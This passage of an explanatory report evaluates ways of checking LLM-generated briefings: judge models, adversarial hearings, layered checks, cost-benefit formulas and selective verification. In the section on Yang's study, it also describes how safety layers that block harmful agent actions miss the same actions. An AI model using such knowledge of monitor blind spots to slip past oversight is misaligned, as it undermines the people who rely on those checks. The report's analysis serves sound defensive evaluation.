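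In one method, an adversarial hearing, one model role quotes passages for or against the claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. Software checks that each quotation appears in the evidence. An auditor then judges what the quotation shows, without knowing which side it was meant to help, and fixed rules turn the surviving quotations into a verdict or no verdict. In the comparison below, the same 9-billion-parameter model filled every role.

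| Method | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Majority of five readings by the same judge | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Adversarial hearing alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| One judge, overruled whenever the hearing reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The hearing did badly alone because it reached no verdict on 132 claims. When it reached one, it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the judge's definite verdicts. Letting it overrule the judge corrected 16 wrong verdicts and spoiled seven right ones, a net gain of nine. Asking the judge five times gave almost the same gain, ten.

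A judge from the same model family but three times larger got only 156 verdicts right because it more often called the evidence insufficient. Using a larger model or one from a different family as the auditor did not make the hearing's verdicts more reliable either. Pavlíček and colleagues scored only the final verdicts, so some correct verdicts may rest on bad reasoning.

No published study appears to have run all five kinds of check on the same outputs, and none of these comparisons involved real decisions. Scores from separate studies can't be used to rank the checks either. Semantic entropy alone had AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.80 in the studies by Gorbett and Jana and by Bera and colleagues and in the two comparisons above, which all used different models, questions and ways of marking answers.

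Some high scores also have little to do with detecting errors. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared detectors that read a model's internal activity with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. When a detector scores about the same as that baseline, its high AUROC may come from the design of the test set.

The choice of judge model can change the result. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges examined answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. They flagged between 3.5 and 39 per cent of answers as hallucinated, depending on the pairing of judge and answering model. Without expert verdicts, nobody can tell whether the strictest judge was finding real errors or raising false alarms. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the ranking of specialised judge models changes with the type of hallucination. An agency therefore has to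 measure detection and false alarm rates on its own outputs.

### What a pass is worth

When an official receives a briefing that has passed a check, the chance that it is still wrong depends on the error rate before the check (e), the check's detection rate (d) and its false alarm rate (f).

A share e of all outputs is wrong, and the check misses 1 − d of them, so e(1 − d) of all outputs are wrong and pass. A share 1 − e is right, and the check passes 1 − f of them, which adds (1 − e)(1 − f). The error rate among passed outputs is therefore:

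e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table uses 1,000 outputs, with e = 10 per cent, d = 60 per cent and f = 5 per cent.

| | Wrong outputs that pass | Right outputs that pass | Error rate among passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One check | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Two independent checks | 16 | 812 | 1.9% |
| Two checks that miss the same errors | 40 | 812 | 4.7% |

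In the last row, the second check's false alarms are independent of the first's, so it removes 43 right outputs and no wrong ones. The agency pays for another check, and an output that passes is slightly more likely to be wrong. That likelihood also depends on the source of the outputs. If 1 per cent of the source's outputs are wrong, about 0.4 per cent of those that pass the single check are wrong, but if 30 per cent are wrong, the figure rises to about 15 per cent.

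Vendors sometimes describe layered systems as if the layers were guaranteed to fail independently. Răduță and colleagues, for example, say that the share of errors that escapes their company's system is the product of the layers' miss rates. This is correct only if the layers fail independently, which they do not measure.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two checks miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a safety system should block. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4 per cent of them, and a judge model missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 1.4 per cent of the actions, which is close to the 1.3 per cent (seven actions) that they did both miss. Two judge models that each missed 10.5 per cent would both miss about 1.1 per cent if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2 per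 cent (29 actions).

A check's score on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of the bad actions but caught a few that the judges had missed.

These results don't apply to an attacker who studies the rules, since the actions in the test were fixed in advance. The developers had also used two of the three collections of actions to improve the rules. On the third, the rules missed more than half of the bad actions. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from shared weaknesses and how much from some actions being hard to recognise.

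Shared errors matter more as the number of checks grows. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains that the errors that pass the first check are disproportionately ones that checks of that kind miss, so each later check receives a harder set than the one before. In a simulated example, half the answers were wrong to begin with and each check caught 70 per cent of wrong answers on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24 per cent of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. With a moderate correlation between the checks, 4.7 per cent were wrong, about 20 times as many.

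Adding more checks cannot remove errors that fool every check. Suppose a tenth of the 100 errors in the example of 1,000 outputs are of this kind. Even with unlimited checks and no false alarms, 10 wrong outputs would pass along with the 900 right ones, so 1.1 per cent of the accepted outputs would be wrong. Han therefore recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

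### When a check pays

A check saves money only when it catches an error. Let L be the loss from an uncaught error, c the cost of running the check once, and r the cost of handling a flag, including investigation and any delay.

The check catches an error in a share e·d of outputs. Each time, the agency pays r instead of L, so the average saving per output is e·d·(L − r). Against this, the agency pays c for every output, plus r for every false alarm, and false alarms occur on a share (1 − e)·f of outputs. The check therefore pays if:

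e·d·(L − r) > c + (1 − e)·f·r

Suppose a briefing recommends suspending the glove supplier, and that acting on a wrong recommendation would cost €20,000 in emergency purchases and legal claims. Running the check costs €5, handling a flag takes €150 of an official's time, and the rates are the same as before. The saving is 0.10 × 0.60 × €19,850 = €1,191 per briefing. The cost is €5 + 0.90 × 0.05 × €150 = €11.75, so the check is easily worth running.

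Now suppose the briefing only recommends putting the supplier on a watch list, and the agency can reverse that with a phone call. An uncaught error costs perhaps €200. The saving falls to 0.06 × €50 = €3, which is less than €11.75, so the check no longer pays. The break-even point is a loss of about €346. (This assumes that somebody will notice the mistake and make the call. A reversible decision that nobody revisits can be as expensive as an irreversible one.)

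Making flags cheaper to handle would change the answer for the watch list. If the software displayed each doubtful claim beside the source passage, and handling a flag cost €20 instead of €150, the saving would be €10.80 and the cost €5.90. Raising the detection rate would not change the answer, because even at 90 per cent the saving would be only €4.50.

The same formula works for a second check if e and d describe the outputs that passed the first one. Suppose that after the €5 check, the agency considers paying a colleague €150 to read all the sources cited in each suspension briefing that passed. About 4.5 per cent of those briefings are wrong. If the colleague catches 60 per cent of the remaining errors and raises false alarms at the same 5 per cent rate, the saving is about €532 and the cost about €157. If the colleague mostly misses the same errors as the first check and catches only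 10 per cent of those remaining, the saving is €89, which is less than the review costs.

The formula also assumes that whoever handles a flag decides correctly. If one false alarm in ten leads the official to reject a sound briefing, and that mistake also costs €20,000, the first check's cost rises by €90 per briefing. The check would still save more than it costs for suspensions, but a check with many false alarms might not.

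### Cheap checks first

Deterministic checks should normally come first because they cost almost nothing to run. With 1,000 briefings and the rates above, running the €5 check before the €150 reading would cost about €139,000, compared with about €154,000 in the reverse order, not counting the handling of flags. The saving is only about a tenth because most briefings pass the first check and still need the second.

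Selective verification saves more by running the expensive check on only some outputs. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) sets two thresholds on a cheap check's score. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to an expensive check. On mathematics and sequential decision tasks, this was about as reliable as running the expensive check on every output, and it cost much less.

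The method depends on how well the cheap check's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) applied it with two very small models as cheap checks. They then built a system that chooses between the two, adjusts their thresholds as it learns, and considers how many other answers to the same question agree with the one being checked. The table gives their results on mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the judge model for the expensive check.

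| Cheap check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Sent to the expensive check | Cost (expensive check on everything = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model only | 23% | 8% | 27% | 37 |
| Larger model only | 42% | 8% | 14% | 34 |
| System that chooses between them | 84% | 19% | 20% | 31 |

The combined system caught far more wrong answers, but it also rejected more than twice as many right ones. Hajihashemi and Shen had set it to keep both kinds of mistake below 20 per cent, and it came close to that limit. An agency would want a much stricter limit for suspensions, which would send more briefings to the expensive check. The study also treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, so any mistakes GPT-4o made would not appear in these figures.

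The system sends the expensive check a small random share of the answers that the cheap check confidently accepted or rejected, so it can discover that a threshold is wrong. This practice is worth copying because a cheap check that confidently accepted bad answers could otherwise continue to do so indefinitely.

### Choosing what to check

Using only disagreement between models to decide which cases to check can be worse than choosing cases at random. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates this for nine models voting on a yes/no question. Each model is normally wrong 20 per cent of the time, but in one case in ten the models share misleading evidence. A separate verifier, which is wrong 2 per cent of the time, can replace the majority's answer in about a quarter of all cases.

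| Which votes the verifier checks | Final error rate if misleading evidence makes each model wrong 80% of the time | If it makes each model wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The closest votes | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Random votes | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| The votes where a check should help most | 7.9% | 6.7% |

When the shared evidence is bad enough, the models often all give the same wrong answer, and a verifier that examines only close votes misses those cases. The best policy in the right-hand column checks the unanimous votes first, about 24 per cent of which are wrong.

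This benefit disappears if the verifier reads the same evidence. In the 80 per cent version, if the verifier is always wrong when the evidence is misleading, checking every case leaves 11.8 per cent of verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.6 per cent with no checks. These figures are calculated, not measured. An agency can find the votes where a check helps most only by testing past cases with known answers. Until then, it should check a random sample of unanimous answers as well as the disagreements.

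Checking every output can do harm even when the budget allows it. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested a small model that answered questions and then, when told to, checked and corrected its own answers. On everyday reasoning questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5 to 72.3 per cent, because the model changed more right answers than wrong ones.

On competition mathematics, the researchers trained a second, smaller model to decide which answers to check. Accuracy was 76.3 per cent with selective checking and 75.5 per cent when every answer was checked. Selective checking also cut the share of answers that changed from right to wrong from 2.2 to 1.0 per cent and used 27 per cent fewer tokens after the first attempt. But allowing the model a longer first attempt worked about as well, with 76.0 per cent accuracy, and used 28 per cent fewer tokens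 in total than selective checking. Many of the original mistakes were answers cut off by the length limit. Before adding checks, an agency should therefore find out whether it can easily improve the outputs themselves.

For an agent, the timing of checks may matter more than their number. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that a coding agent solved 76.6 per cent of its tasks when a verifier examined only the closing phase, about 4 per cent of the agent's steps. It solved 75.0 per cent when the verifier ran every five steps, which meant checking 21 per cent of steps. The difference is small, but the extra checks evidently weren't worth running.

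Later checks also need the evidence from earlier ones. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a chain for small models that screens the request, retrieves documents and then decides whether to release the answer. Without the earlier evidence, the final check's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 69.5 per cent, although the check was unchanged.

This suggests a workable order for checking a suspension briefing. Software first looks up every reference and queries the live certificate register. A judge model then compares each claim with its cited passage, and a second model makes its own forecast from the delivery record. Next, an adversarial reviewer looks for flaws in the forecast, whether or not the models agree. Finally, the official receives the unresolved flags with the passages behind them. For a watch-list entry, the agency could stop after the lookups.

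But the official should also read passages the model didn't flag. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human and AI reviewers of the same research papers mostly flagged different paragraphs. A person who only confirms or dismisses a model's flags would miss much of what they would have flagged on their own.

### Vera, a commercial chain of checks

Some companies now sell chains of this kind. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026) describes Vera, which a Dutch start-up of the same name launched in July. Anthropic's Claude writes an answer, OpenAI's GPT checks the facts, xAI's Grok looks for weak arguments, and Perplexity searches the web to verify the sources. The user can see where the models disagreed and how they resolved each disagreement.

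Vera combines cross-model checking, adversarial review and source verification. Using models from four rival companies is sensible, but it doesn't make their errors independent, as the studies of shared mistakes found. IO+ presents Vera as a way to eliminate hallucinations but gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or test result, and no independent evaluation appears to be public. IO+ also doesn't mention any deterministic lookup in a customer's records or an official register.

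One feature could interfere with the source check. Before any text leaves the customer's computers, Vera replaces sensitive details, such as names and dates, with artificial ones, and it restores the originals at the end. If it replaced the glove supplier's name, Perplexity would search for a company that doesn't exist. If it replaced the certificate's expiry date, no search could reveal that the original date was outdated. IO+ does not explain how Vera avoids this.

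The agency could test Vera before buying it, using a few hundred old briefings whose errors are all known. From Vera's record of each dispute, the agency could then count how many errors each model caught that the earlier ones had missed, and how many got past all of them.
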